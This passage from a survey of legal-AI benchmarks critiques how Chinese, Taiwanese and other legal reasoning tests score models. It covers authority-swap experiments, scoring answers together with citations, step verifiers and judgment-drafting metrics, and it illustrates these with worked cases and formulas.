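| CaseHOLD | US courts | Name of a precedent | 0.0–21.7% |
| ContractNLI | No court; private confidentiality agreements | Contractual duty | 43.3–50.0% |

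When told to name the governing authority, the models named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of responses. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that a correct citation is a poor indicator of whether the verdict depends on the cited authority.

The percentages in the table should be read with care, because two authorities can lead to the same correct answer. If the prison staff violated neither right, for example, "no" is correct both times. The team therefore ran a further test on cases where the correct answers differ, so a model answering both correctly would change its verdict every time. Five models changed their verdicts in only 21.4% to 53.3% of the ECHR cases and 33.3% to 66.7% of the SCOTUS cases. This is the study's best evidence. The CaseHOLD result is much weaker, because the surrounding text still contains the legal point after the name is removed. The correct answer therefore stays the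 same, and keeping it is not an error.

The study also measured how often verdicts changed when the law did not. Rewording an ECHR question without changing its meaning changed 13.8% to 23.3% of the verdicts. For two of the five models, an invented authority with no legal standing changed more verdicts than the real swap did. Some of the changes in the table are therefore probably reactions to a new prompt rather than to new law.

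A last experiment added a false note to the case facts, with an instruction to find a violation. Five models then found one in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases. But they had often found a violation without the note, and adding it changed their verdict in only 18.5% to 41.4% of cases. As with other edits, the fair comparison is with the same model's answer to the unedited case.

The main weakness of this design is that swapping the authority also changes the question. A tester using Chinese statutes can avoid this by asking the same question, such as "What crime did he commit?", with either the real Article 269 or an edited version in the prompt.

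### Objections and replies

Edited cases can be unnatural because a judge who has decided to convict writes the whole account with that result in mind, and adding one sentence about self-defence leaves the rest unchanged. If the model still predicts guilt, it may be responding to the remaining text, which a real acquittal would not contain. Editors can reduce this problem by rewriting every passage that the change affects. Testers can then ask lawyers who have not seen the original to decide the edited case, and drop it if the lawyers don't reach the expected result. As a control, testers can also add sentences of similar length that have no legal effect. If these change the answer as often as the self-defence sentence does, the model is probably reacting to the editing.

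Testing with a false statute can also penalize knowledge of the real law. A good lawyer who is given a version of Article 269 with a weapon requirement should say that the text is wrong, but a model that answers "robbery, because the real article has no such requirement" fails the test. Test designers can prevent this by stating in the prompt that the legislature has just amended the article, or that the shop is in an invented country with its own code. The invented country makes the test fairer because it removes most of the conflict with the model's training. Real amendments do conflict with that training, however, and users need models to follow them. Both versions are worth running, because a model that follows the weapon requirement in the invented country but not in China can evidently apply the rule, so its memory of the real article probably caused the error. Using real amendments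 passed after the model's training would avoid false law altogether, but there are few of them.

Even a correct change of answer may come from bad reasoning. When the punch disappears from the phone case, so does the only violent word in the story, and a model that links violence with robbery will switch to theft for that reason alone. One edit for each element makes this shortcut easier to detect. Compare the correct answers with those of a crude rule that predicts robbery whenever a story contains both a theft and violence:

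| Version | Is it robbery? | Crude rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | Yes | Yes |
| He had paid for the phone, and the guard stopped him by mistake | No | No |
| He runs without hitting anyone | No | No |
| He hits the guard in the street the next day | No | Yes |
| He hits the guard at the door over an old debt, before the guard suspects a theft | No | Yes |

The crude rule gets three of the five right, which would look respectable as an average, but it fails if passing requires all five. A model that guessed yes or no at random would pass about 3% of the time, since (1/2)⁵ is 1/32.

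A model could pass all five and still explain the original case badly, for instance by saying that the man took the phone by force. *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* measures how combinations of phrases in the input contribute to a model's judgment, to find faulty patterns behind answers that look correct. In the version where a stranger throws the punch, this analysis might show that the model had counted the stranger's violence against the thief.

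## Right answers with wrong legal reasons

A test that compares only charges gives the same score to a well-reasoned answer of "robbery" in the phone case and to one with a false explanation. A program can easily catch some of the false explanations by also checking the cited law.

### Scoring the answer and the authority together

Joint scoring records two things about each response: whether the answer is right, and whether the response cites the governing authority, the provision that decides the question. In the phone case that is Article 269, so there are four possible results:

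| | Cites Article 269 | Does not cite Article 269 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "robbery" | "Robbery. He stole the phone, then hit the guard to get away (Article 269)." | "Robbery. He took the phone by force (Article 263)." |
| Answers "theft" | "Theft. One punch is not violence under Article 269." | "Theft. He pocketed the phone (Article 264)." |

A benchmark that scores only the answer counts both responses in the top row as correct and both in the bottom row as equally wrong, although the one on the bottom left found the right rule but misapplied it. A tester should report the share of responses in each cell. Averaging the two scores would give the top right and bottom left cells the same mark, even though their errors need different fixes.

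### The Taiwan audit

Liao's August 2026 audit, *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, applied this method to Taiwanese law, using 238 four-option questions from the 2022 and 2025 Taiwan bar examinations, 118 on civil law and 120 on criminal law. Two commercial solution manuals supplied the answers and the governing provisions, which Liao checked against Taiwan's official database of laws.

Four models answered each question five times. The prompt told them to reason step by step but did not ask for citations. A program then extracted every provision they cited and counted a hit if at least one matched the key. These are the results for criminal law, as percentages of each model's responses:

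| Model | Right answer, article cited | Right answer, article missed | Wrong answer, article cited | Wrong answer, article missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.6 | 42.4 | 15.2 | 20.8 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 18.5 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.5 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 44.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 10.2 |

Between 24.0% and 42.4% of responses gave the right answer without the governing article, and 15.2% to 21.7% gave the article but the wrong answer.

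Someone who wants to know how far to trust a right answer needs a different figure, the share of right answers that lack the article. For Qwen it is

24.0 / (24.0 + 44.8) = 34.9%

The same calculation gives 66.3% for Gemma. The rates in civil law were higher, at 45.0% for Qwen and at least 88% for each of the other three models.

On Question 42, a civil law question, Gemma chose the correct option in all five runs but never cited the governing provision, Article 1146 of Taiwan's Civil Code, which lets an heir recover an inheritance from someone who has infringed it. It made 15 other citations, including articles on guardianship and family councils. Seven of the ten possible pairs of runs had no provision in common. If Gemma had been following some other sound line of argument, it would probably have cited the same provisions each time.

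The table also shows that citing the right article gave almost no indication of whether the answer was right. When Qwen cited the governing article in a criminal question, it answered correctly 68.1% of the time (44.8 out of 65.8), compared with 70.2% when it didn't. LLaMA answered correctly 46.0% of the time in both cases.

One explanation is that the models attach article numbers to conclusions they reached in some other way. Another is that many of the questions don't require the article, since a model can often find the right option by eliminating the other three. Liao accepts that this may make the mismatch larger than in open-ended work. The audit is strong evidence that answer accuracy is a poor guide to citation accuracy, but weaker evidence that the models reasoned badly, because citing the right article is only one part of an argument.

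Some of the misses are responses that cite no provision at all. Of Qwen's 24.0%, 21.8 points come from responses that cited only other provisions and 2.2 from responses with no citation. For Gemma, the figures are 27.1 and 15.3 points. Omitting a citation that nobody asked for makes an answer incomplete, which is a lesser fault than citing the wrong law, so testers should count the two separately.

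Since one match is enough, a model can raise its hit rate by citing more articles, so hits also need careful interpretation. Most of Qwen's right answers that cited the governing article (38.8 of 44.8 points) also cited other provisions. Some of these extra citations may be proper, as when a response to the phone case cites Article 263 along with Article 269.

How often models cite articles depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. In a further test on the civil questions, Liao told the models they could reason without an article number if they were unsure of it. For three of the models, the share of responses with a citation fell from between 71% and 90% to about 5%, while accuracy changed by less than one point. Qwen still cited articles in 57.3% of its responses, down from 96.4%, and its accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Joint scores from two benchmarks are therefore comparable only if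 both gave the same instructions about citing. The result also suggests that the models did not need the article numbers, but testing whether a cited authority affects an answer requires a swap like those in the previous section.

The percentages are less precise than they look because each question was run five times, and the repeated runs are not independent. If Qwen behaves much the same way each time, its 24.0% is effectively based on about 120 observations, with a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. None of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026.

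Liao also tested the models on 30 questions about mainland China's Civil Code. Three of the models cited a provision in 89 of 90 responses, and Qwen cited one in all 88 of its available responses. This test counted only whether a citation was present, without checking it against a key or combining it with the answer, so the results can't be compared with the Taiwanese figures.

### Errors behind correct answers on mainland law

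For mainland law, the best-known figure of this kind comes from *LexAgentHallu*, released in September 2026, which uses a much broader definition of error. Of its 3,414 questions, 1,872 are objective, meaning they have a fixed answer. It tests agents, which can search for statutes and cases, look up the text of an article and browse the web before they answer. The 18 configurations tested are three models trained as legal agents and five general-purpose models that each run in three agent frameworks.

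A model judge checks the whole record of the agent's work for 19 types of substantive legal error. They fall into four groups, covering authorities, legal concepts, procedure and the application of law to facts. The errors include inventing an article, misstating an element of a rule, giving the wrong deadline for an appeal and overlooking a material fact.

On average, 68% of correct answers to the objective questions contained at least one of these errors, ranging from 61% for GPT-5.4 in one framework to 78% for Qwen3.5-9B in another. These figures do not show that two out of three correct answers from legal AI in general contain bad law.

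The questions are unusually hard, to begin with. The team gave each closed question to six models, four times each, and kept it only if all 24 attempts failed. Filtering like this can change the rate enormously, even when the tested model stays the same. Suppose a model knows the law behind 840 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses on the other 160, getting 40 of them right by luck. It has 880 right answers, of which 40, or 4.5%, have no sound basis. Now remove 800 questions that it knows. It has 80 right answers left, and the same 40 lucky guesses make up half of them. (A question that defeats 24 attempts is also more likely than most to have a faulty answer key, although annotators with legal training checked the keys.)

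A single error of any type is enough to count a response as flawed. A wrong paragraph number counts as much as an invented statute. If all 19 types applied to every response and occurred independently, each would need to appear in only 5.8% of responses to produce the reported average:

1 − (1 − 0.058)¹⁹ = 68%

The errors tend to occur together. Across all tasks, including the open-ended ones and those the agents got wrong, the configurations made between 26% and 36% of the types of error that applied to a question. Many of the flawed responses therefore probably had more than one error.

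How serious the errors are matters more than how many there are. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study outside law, examined 24 written chains of reasoning that reached the correct answer but contained an error:

| Where the error was | Cases |
|---|---|
| In a line of thought that the model was only exploring, or that it later corrected | 8 |
| In a supplementary claim | 7 |
| In a calculation that did not affect the conclusion | 7 |
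| In the argument that supported the answer | 2 |

Depending on the definition, either all 24 chains were unsound or only two were. Legal questions may produce a different mix. But the judge's instructions in *LexAgentHallu* don't exempt substantive errors that the agent corrects before answering, so some of its 68% may belong in the first row.

The judge itself makes mistakes. On a sample of 1,395 decisions, it agreed with legal experts 86.9% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 95.1% of the time. That is respectable for a single decision, but each response goes through many. If a flawless response goes through 15 checks and the judge wrongly reports an error in 5% of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

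1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%

The published figures don't separate false alarms from missed errors, so nobody can correct the 68% for either. The team takes the narrow range, from 61% to 78%, as a sign that substantive errors hardly depend on the model or framework, but a steady rate of false alarms would also narrow the range. Errors in how the agents worked, such as misusing a search tool, varied far more, affecting from 7% to 85% of correct answers.

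The benchmark shows that correct answers to very hard questions often contain legal errors, even when the agent can look up the law. A tester would need an unfiltered sample of questions to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. It would also help to report separately any errors about the governing rule or the facts that satisfy it, since a lawyer could not rely on an answer that gets either wrong.

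### Scoring each step

Scoring an argument one step at a time can show where it fails. In *LegalReasoner*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this while predicting court decisions. A second model, the verifier, scores each step, and the system tries to repair any step that scores below 0.5. The team trained and tested the system on 58,130 Hong Kong cases, and also tested the method on a dataset of mainland criminal cases.

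The training scores for the verifier combine three criteria. "Correctness" is whether the step fits the facts and follows legal logic. "Progressiveness" is whether it moves the argument towards a judgment. GPT-4 rates both, with the court's own reasoning and decision in front of it. For "Potential", a model continues the argument from that step several times, and the program counts how many of the continuations end in the court's decision:

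Potential = continuations that reach the court's decision / all continuations

The lowest of the three becomes the score for the step. Here is how two steps in the phone case might do, with invented scores:

| Step | Correctness | Progressiveness | Potential | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He took the phone by force." | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "He took the phone without touching anyone." | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

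The first step is false, but it has high Potential because it usually leads to the verdict of robbery. Since the system takes the lowest score, the step still scores low if GPT-4 detects the falsehood. The second step is true and essential to a proper analysis under Article 269, but a model that continues from it may fail to apply that article and conclude that the crime is theft. The system then gives the step a low score and treats it as an error because of the other model's later mistake.

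Potential therefore reintroduces answer matching into a method meant to assess reasoning, along with the weaknesses of an answer key taken from one court's decision. Because Shi and colleagues reduce each decision to supporting or rejecting the plaintiff's claim, a model that guesses after a useless step will match the court about half the time.

Some evidence supports the Potential criterion. The team labelled 160 steps by hand and compared the labels with the verifier's. Accuracy was 85.7% with all three criteria, 83.2% without Progressiveness, 80.6% without Correctness and 78.3% without Potential. Removing Potential lowered accuracy the most, although the difference from the full system is only about 12 steps. Bad steps tend to lead to bad results, so the result contains some information about the steps.

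In one of the Hong Kong examples, a woman slipped in a railway station and sued the operator. The system's first analysis treated the operator as liable whether or not it had been careless, but the law required only reasonable care. Under the wrong rule the woman would have won, but the court dismissed her claim, so checking the continuations against the verdict could expose the mistake. If the operator had been careless, both rules would have led to the same verdict. The system's answer would then have been right despite its wrong legal reason, and the check could have missed the error.

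The main results measure agreement with the courts, so they don't settle whether the system's reasoning became sounder. Agreement was 80.3% on the Hong Kong cases and 77.0% on the mainland cases, compared with 72.4% and 68.2% for the same base model fine-tuned to predict judgments directly. The team had also used GPT-4 to add facts to each case from the court's reasoning and judgment, so that the facts would be sufficient to reach the court's decision. GPT-4 and legal reviewers then checked that the facts did not give the result away, but the added facts still hint at it because they reflect the judge's view of which facts matter.

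Other designs score the reasoning steps against something besides the verdict. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) describes a system that gets one training reward for predicting the sentence and another for identifying the factors that affect it, such as the amount of money involved or whether the crime took place in public. The second reward is there because a correct prediction gives the model no useful feedback on faulty reasoning.

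*Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025), which uses mainland Chinese law, compares a model's reasoning with an analysis that experts have divided into parts. The score is the share of these parts that appear in the model's response, and a model judge separately grades the argument's coherence. A correct verdict reached by luck adds little to the score, but a model also loses marks when it reasons soundly in a way the experts did not include.

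### Defensible alternative provisions

The same problem affects any test whose answer key lists only one governing authority. Suppose a self-employed hairdresser carelessly burns a customer's scalp, and the question is whether the customer can claim compensation. A lawyer could rely on Article 577 of the Civil Code, because the hairdresser performed the contract badly, or on Article 1165, because the hairdresser negligently injured someone. Article 186 lets the customer choose between the two claims. If the key lists only Article 577, a model that argues the case correctly under Article 1165 is scored as giving the right answer with the wrong law.

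The Taiwan audit has this weakness, as Liao acknowledges. Its key contains the provision most directly applicable to the correct option, so the program counts a citation to a relevant alternative as a miss. The published figures limit how much this could matter. If none of Qwen's other citations in criminal law were defensible, 34.9% of its right answers lacked proper authority. If all of them were defensible, only the responses with no citation lacked it, and the rate falls to 3.2% (2.2 out of 68.8). A lawyer could narrow this range considerably by reading a random sample of the misses.

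*LexAgentHallu* draws the checklist for each question only from the reference answer. The judge is told not to penalise a response for citing only some of the listed sources. But it must report a real provision as an error if the provision is "inapplicable" to the case, and it must decide this using only the checklist. In the hairdresser's case, a judge whose checklist mentions only Article 577 could easily report Article 1165 as a mistake.

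According to *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026), German examination law forbids examiners from marking a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently with weighty reasons. They may still give it fewer points than a stronger solution. The rule protects students and does not bind Chinese benchmarks, but it is a reasonable standard for them because lawyers in any country can disagree about a close question.

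Instructing a model judge to credit alternative solutions may not be enough to make it grade them as humans do. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German case analysis, instructs its judge to give comparable points to defensible alternatives that fit the facts and are methodically argued. Even so, Nagl reports that results reached by a different route from the reference solution were among the points on which the judge and human graders disagreed most.

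Graders can disagree even about whether a free-text answer is correct. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai exam essay on partnership law that three model judges placed in the categories for a correct final answer. Two human graders judged the same conclusion incorrect but gave credit for the reasoning. Under joint scoring, the essay's row in the table would depend on who graded it.

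A benchmark builder can deal with much of this by replacing the single authority in the key with a list of accepted sets. A response counts as a hit if it cites every provision in at least one of the sets:

| Question | Accepted sets | Does not count alone |
|---|---|---|
| Phone case | {269} | 263, 264 |
| Hairdresser | {577}, {1165} | 186 |

Citing Article 186 alone does not count because it only lets the customer choose which claim to bring. The answer must also cite the law that governs the chosen claim. Similarly, an answer in the phone case can include Article 263, but it must still cite Article 269.

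Two lawyers should independently draw up the sets of acceptable provisions. If they choose different provisions and each can defend the choice, the builder can accept both and keep the question, which STARD would have dropped. Each set also needs a date and a jurisdiction, so that a repealed article or Taiwan's Article 329 is not accepted as an alternative.

Longer lists make it easier for a model to score by citing everything. To prevent this, the prompt can ask the model to name the one legal basis its conclusion depends on, and the program can score only that. The key should also record the elements that go with each basis. A response that relies on Article 1165 has to show that the hairdresser was at fault, while one that relies on Article 577 has to show a contract and a failure to perform it properly. A response that cites one article but argues the elements of the other should not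 earn full credit.

No list of provisions will be complete, so when a response has the right answer and cites a real provision that appears in none of the sets, the program should mark the response as unresolved and pass it to a lawyer. If the lawyer accepts the provision, the builder adds it to the key and rescores every model. Until that review is finished, the builder can publish a range of scores, as in the calculation for Qwen.

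The grader needs testing as well. Nagl's review of work up to October 2026 found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested with alternative answers that are also defensible. A lawyer could set up a simple test by writing two equally good answers to the hairdresser question, one under each article, and a third that cites Article 1165 but never mentions fault. A sound grader should accept the first two and mark down the third.

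## Scoring a complete judgment

Most of the tests described so far ask for a charge, an article or a short answer, but a court has to combine these in one document. In a judgment-writing test, the model drafts the reasoning and the disposition from the earlier parts of a real judgment, and the tester compares the draft with what the court wrote.

### Two drafts with the same average

Suppose the court in the phone case convicted the man of robbery, took his confession into account, and gave him 40 months and a fine of 4,000 yuan. Two models draft the judgment (the methods behind the scores come later in this section):

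| Part | Court | Draft A | Score | Draft B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | Robbery | Robbery | 1.00 | Robbery | 1.00 |
| Articles | 67, 263, 269 | 263 | 0.50 | 67, 263, 269 | 1.00 |
| Reasons | Theft, then violence to escape; confession | Took the phone by force; confession | 0.40 | Same as the court's | 1.00 |
| Prison term | 40 months | 48 months | 0.83 | 12 months | 0.30 |
| Fine | 4,000 yuan | 5,000 yuan | 0.80 | 1,000 yuan | 0.25 |
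| Average | | | 0.71 | | 0.71 |

Draft A treats the man as a mugger, while Draft B applies Article 269 correctly but imposes a sentence two years below the legal minimum. A lawyer would have to correct these errors in completely different ways, which the average score doesn't show.

Measures of text similarity are worse, because judgments share many stock phrases. Hu and colleagues, who released the benchmark ChJGBench in November 2026, give the example of a defendant named Luo, whom a court convicted of stealing about a million yuan from a home. A draft that convicted Luo of fraud under the wrong article still scored 0.70 on ROUGE-L and 0.91 on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words. A model judge gave it 3 out of 10, which is about right but doesn't show where the error is. Scoring the parts separately does show this, with 0 for the charge and 0.25 for the articles.

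### Choosing the cases

ChJGBench has 3,462 judgments that courts issued between 2019 and 2024: 1,650 civil, 1,022 criminal and 790 administrative. Administrative cases are disputes with government bodies, for example over a penalty or a refused permit.

A random sample would contain mostly common disputes. The team therefore sorted the judgments by type and year, then gave rarer categories a better chance of selection within each group. If P is a category's real share of the cases, they take the square root of every P and rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives a smoothed share S. The chance of drawing the category is

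Q = 0.3P + 0.7S

Suppose a group has only two charges, with real shares of 90% and 10%. The square roots are 0.949 and 0.316, which rescale to 75% and 25%. The rarer charge then has a chance of 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 25% = 20.5%, about double its real share.

This gives rare charges more weight without making them as frequent as common ones. So an average over ChJGBench does not estimate how a model would do on a court's ordinary workload. For that, a tester would have to weight each category by its share of that workload.

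### From a draft to 13 kinds of score

Three kinds of score apply to every case: the articles cited, the disputed issues identified and the justification given. The others depend on the type of case:

| Type of case | Additional scores |
|---|---|
| Criminal | Charge, prison term, fine, whether the defendant is a repeat offender, whether anything supports leniency |
| Civil | Whether the plaintiff wins fully, partly or not at all; payments ordered |
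| Administrative | The same two, plus orders such as annulling an official decision |

The language model Qwen3-Plus first extracts the relevant items from the draft, such as the articles or the amount of a fine. Fixed formulas then compare the draft's articles, charges and amounts with the court's. Qwen3-Plus never gives an overall mark. In a check of 5,000 extractions, 99.4% were correct.

Issues, justifications and administrative orders need one more step, because two texts can express the same point in different words. Qwen3-Plus lists the points in the court's text and in the draft, then labels every possible pair as equivalent (worth 1), partially equivalent (0.5) or not equivalent (0). A program pairs up the points so as to get the highest total, W, using each point at most once. With m points from the court and n from the draft,

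score = 2W / (m + n)

In the phone case, the court gives three reasons: the man took the phone secretly, which is theft; he hit the guard at the scene to avoid arrest, which makes it robbery; and his confession supports a lighter sentence. Draft A gives two reasons, that he used force to take the phone and that he confessed. Only the confession matches, so W is 1 and the score is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4.

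The score also depends on how Qwen3-Plus divides the text into points. Suppose the court's reasoning contains one point, and the draft makes the same point in two halves. Each half is partially equivalent, but only one can be paired, so the score is 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 2) = 0.33. Qwen3-Plus is prompted to divide both texts into the smallest possible points, which should make this less common.

### Terms, fines and payments

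For amounts of money and lengths of sentence, ChJGBench uses a formula that *JuDGE* had already used for prison terms and fines in March 2025. If a is the model's figure and b is the court's,

score = 1 − |a − b| / max(a, b)

A model that predicts 12 months where the court imposed 18 scores 1 − 6/18 = 0.667, which is the same as dividing the smaller figure by the larger. An error of one month therefore gives a score of 0.5 when the model predicts one month and the court imposed two, but 0.99 when the model predicts 119 months and the court imposed 120.

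Gemini 3 Pro has the highest average score for prison terms in ChJGBench, at 0.786. If the court gave 40 months, a prediction with that score would be about 31 or 51 months. ChJGBench's formula, like LawBench's, ignores the lawful range, so it can score an unlawful sentence above a lawful one.

The extraction rules remove other differences that matter a great deal to a defendant. A one-year suspended sentence and a year of public surveillance, which offenders serve in the community, both count as 12 months, the same as a year in prison. A death sentence with a reprieve has the same label as one without, so this score would not reflect the distinction at issue in the Supreme People's Court's two guiding cases on murder.

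The payment formulas also ignore payers who appear only in the model's draft. If a court orders a driver to pay 50,000 yuan and the model's draft orders both the driver and an innocent employer to pay that amount, the payment score is still a perfect 1. Anyone who reuses the formulas should add a penalty for payers the court did not name.

### Good outcomes with few of the right articles

Hu and colleagues tested nine models, the newest of which was GPT-5.4, so none is among the strongest of late 2026. These are the best scores on some of the parts, with those of Qwen3-Max for comparison:

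| Part | Best score | Best model | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal: charge | 0.977 | Grok-4 | 0.972 |
| Criminal: prison term | 0.786 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.760 |
| Criminal: articles | 0.746 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.643 |
| Criminal: fine | 0.611 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.594 |
| Civil: outcome | 0.828 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.741 |
| Civil: payments | 0.758 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.734 |
| Civil: articles | 0.595 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.216 |
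| Administrative: outcome | 0.852 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.829 |
| Administrative: articles | 0.578 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.429 |
| Administrative: payments | 0.441 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.311 |

Qwen3-Max often predicts who wins a civil case but names few of the articles the court relied on. Averages hide differences like this, both within one model and between models. DeepSeek-R1 and LegalOne, a small legal model, have almost the same civil average (0.658 and 0.657), but LegalOne is much better at naming the articles (0.424 against 0.232), and R1 is better at giving the court's reasons (0.698 against 0.590).

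The difference between the scores for outcomes and articles is somewhat smaller than it looks. Random guessing among the three possible civil outcomes would score up to about a third, while guessing among thousands of articles would score close to zero.

A model can also score well on the charge by copying the prosecutors' accusation, which is included in its input. A better measure would be the model's score on cases where the court convicted the defendant of a different crime than the prosecutors alleged.

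### Why the article scores are low

A low article score could reflect the scoring method instead of the model's knowledge. A citation counts only if both the statute and the article number match the court's. The program has a table of alternative statute names, so a model shouldn't lose marks for writing "Civil Code" instead of the full official title. But a correct citation would still be marked wrong if it used a name missing from the table. A tester could look for these errors by rescoring the drafts on article numbers alone.

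Another possibility is that the citations were outside the reasoning section, the only place the program looks for them. In a Chinese judgment, the main list of articles usually comes in the sentence that introduces the disposition, and *JuDGE* counts that sentence as part of the disposition. A model that put the sentence there in ChJGBench could score zero even if its list were perfect. But every model saw three worked examples of the format, and Qwen3-Max scored 0.643 on articles in criminal cases, so this explanation requires that it misplaced its citations mainly in civil cases.

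Old law is a more serious candidate. The civil judgments from 2019 and 2020 predate the Civil Code, and some later ones apply the earlier statutes to older events. Models tend to cite the Code anyway, as Huang and colleagues found. Suppose a third of the civil cases used the old statutes and a model got no articles right in any of them. Its average on the rest would then be its overall score divided by two-thirds:

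Gemini 3 Pro: 0.595 / 0.667 = 0.89

Qwen3-Max: 0.216 / 0.667 = 0.32

On this assumption, old law could explain most of Gemini's lost marks but not most of Qwen's. Scores by year would settle the question, but Hu and colleagues do not publish them.

Models also score low on newer cases, where old law can't be the main reason. *JurisBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on traffic-accident disputes, using only judgments published in 2024 or later. Most of these accidents probably happened after the Code took effect, yet the best score for naming articles on the simple cases was 0.535, again from Gemini 3 Pro, and Qwen3-Instruct scored 0.336.

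Renumbering may also have lowered some scores in ChJGBench. Civil judgments often cite the Civil Procedure Law, whose rule on the burden of proof moved from Article 64 to Article 67 in January 2022. A model gets no credit for citing the right rule under the wrong year's article number. Scoring procedural and substantive articles separately would show how much renumbering affects the results.

Finally, the models may have left articles out. ChJGBench's prompt tells them not to invent citations they are unsure of, and in Liao's experiment on Taiwanese law, similar permission to omit citations made most models cite far less. F1 alone doesn't distinguish an omitted article from a wrong one. *JuDGE* reports precision and recall separately. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without special training, had a precision of 0.816 and a recall of 0.505 there, which means that most of the articles it cited were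 right but it missed about half of those in the key.

Gemini and Qwen3-Max received the same cases, prompt and table of names, so the gap of 0.379 between their scores must come from the models themselves. They may have differed in what law they knew, how readily they cited it or where they put it in the judgment. A court could not issue a judgment that omits its legal basis, so the low scores matter even if the reasoning behind the drafts was better than the scores suggest.

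### Agreement with the court's reasons

The justification score seems to come closest to measuring legal reasoning, since it compares the facts, rules and conclusions in the model's judgment with those in the court's. But this is still a more detailed way of checking whether the model matches one court's answer.

The labelling instructions explicitly forbid Qwen3-Plus from calling two reasons equivalent just because the model's reason is plausible and leads to the same result. This rule is sensible for Draft A, whose reason is false. It is less fair to a model that gives a good argument the court did not use, such as negligence instead of breach of contract in the hairdresser's case.

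The check on Qwen3-Plus showed the same difficulty. The model's labels agreed less closely with those of legal professionals for justifications (a kappa of 0.70) than for disputed issues (0.82) or administrative orders (0.89). Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to legally plausible reasoning that differed from the court's.

A high justification score doesn't show that a model had the right law either. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.698 for justification in civil cases but 0.232 for articles. Under the instructions, a reason that lacks an important legal ground is at most partially equivalent. If each of the court's reasons had rested on a specific article and R1 had missed it every time, R1 could not have scored above 0.5. So probably either many of the court's reasons, as extracted, didn't name an article, or Qwen3-Plus overlooked R1's omissions.

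A fairer version would have lawyers list other acceptable reasons for each case, as they can for statutory articles. Without such a list, a justification score is best read as measuring how closely the model followed the original court's argument.

### How errors accumulate

In ChJGBench, the model receives settled facts and has to produce the rest of the judgment in a single step. Real cases move through stages, and a mistake about what the parties are disputing can make every later stage wrong. JurisBench, from July 2026, divides a civil case into four stages with nine tasks.

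Its main set has 1,000 traffic-accident cases. Chen and colleagues started with 64,504 documents, but only 3,204 had all the necessary parts. The part most often missing was a clear statement of the disputed issues, which the extraction failed to find in 86% of the documents. The remaining cases are therefore unusually well organised.

In the first experiment, the model receives the correct results of the earlier stages before each new one. These are the scores on the 394 simple cases, with a running product of Gemini's:

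| Task | Qwen3-Instruct | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini, multiplied so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dispute | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.98 |
| Disputed issues | 0.798 | 0.684 | 0.67 |
| Relevant facts | 0.892 | 0.917 | 0.62 |
| Applicable laws | 0.602 | 0.689 | 0.42 |
| Applicable articles | 0.336 | 0.535 | 0.23 |
| Reasoning | 0.924 | 0.919 | 0.21 |
| Compensation, within 10% | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.17 |
| Outcome | 0.710 | 0.693 | 0.12 |
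| Court for an appeal | 0.660 | 0.669 | 0.08 |

Multiplying the scores for all nine tasks gives 7.9% for Gemini and 5.0% for Qwen. Chen and colleagues call this a success rate, but it is not the share of cases that the model got right. Some of the scores measure similarity, and a similarity of 0.919 does not mean a text has a 91.9% chance of being correct. Multiplying the scores also assumes that success on one task is unrelated to success on another. The product also falls as tasks are added, so a model that scored 0.9 on all nine would end up with 39%.

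The reasoning score is especially hard to interpret. It barely separates the ten models, which all scored between 0.909 and 0.930. When the team counted how many of the annotators' keywords appeared in the reasoning, Gemini's contained 20% and Qwen's 29%. Keyword counts can miss correct points expressed in other words, but the large gap between these percentages and the similarity scores suggests that text can score high on similarity merely by sounding like a judgment.

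In the second experiment, Gemini and Qwen had to work from their own earlier answers. A score of zero on any task ended the case. The first zeros were distributed like this:

| Task where the case first failed | Qwen3-Instruct | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Type of dispute | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| Disputed issues | 23.0% | 50.6% |
| Relevant facts | 37.4% | 17.6% |
| Applicable articles | 7.2% | 1.6% |
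| Court for an appeal | 22.5% | 13.9% |
| Other tasks | 7.2% | 13.0% |

Chen and colleagues describe finding the articles as a "hard filter", but few cases ended at that step. One correct article out of several is enough to avoid a zero, so a case can continue even if the model missed the governing authority. But naming the wrong court for an appeal ends the case, although a clerk could easily correct that error. Test builders who use a stopping rule should base it on errors that would make the later work useless.

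By the last task, the average product was 7.22% for Gemini and 5.12% for Qwen, counting only the cases that remained. The average for all cases must be lower, by an amount that depends on how many remained. These figures are close to the 7.9% and 5.0% from the first experiment, where the models had correct inputs throughout. The two experiments therefore show that losses accumulate over many tasks, but not how much an early mistake lowers later scores. To measure that, a tester could compare a model's scores on the same late task when it is given correct inputs and when it uses its own earlier outputs.

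Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALWORLD*, tested the effect of an early mistake directly. Their system simulates a civil dispute from the first consultation to the appeal, with language models as clients, lawyers and judges. The team replaced a lawyer's written pleading with a better or worse version, then ran the trial again:

| Pleading | First trial, before and after | Appeal hearing, before and after |
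|---|---|---|
| Worse | 55.1 → 28.2 | 57.8 → 29.7 |
| Better | 54.7 → 62.7 | 56.8 → 66.8 |

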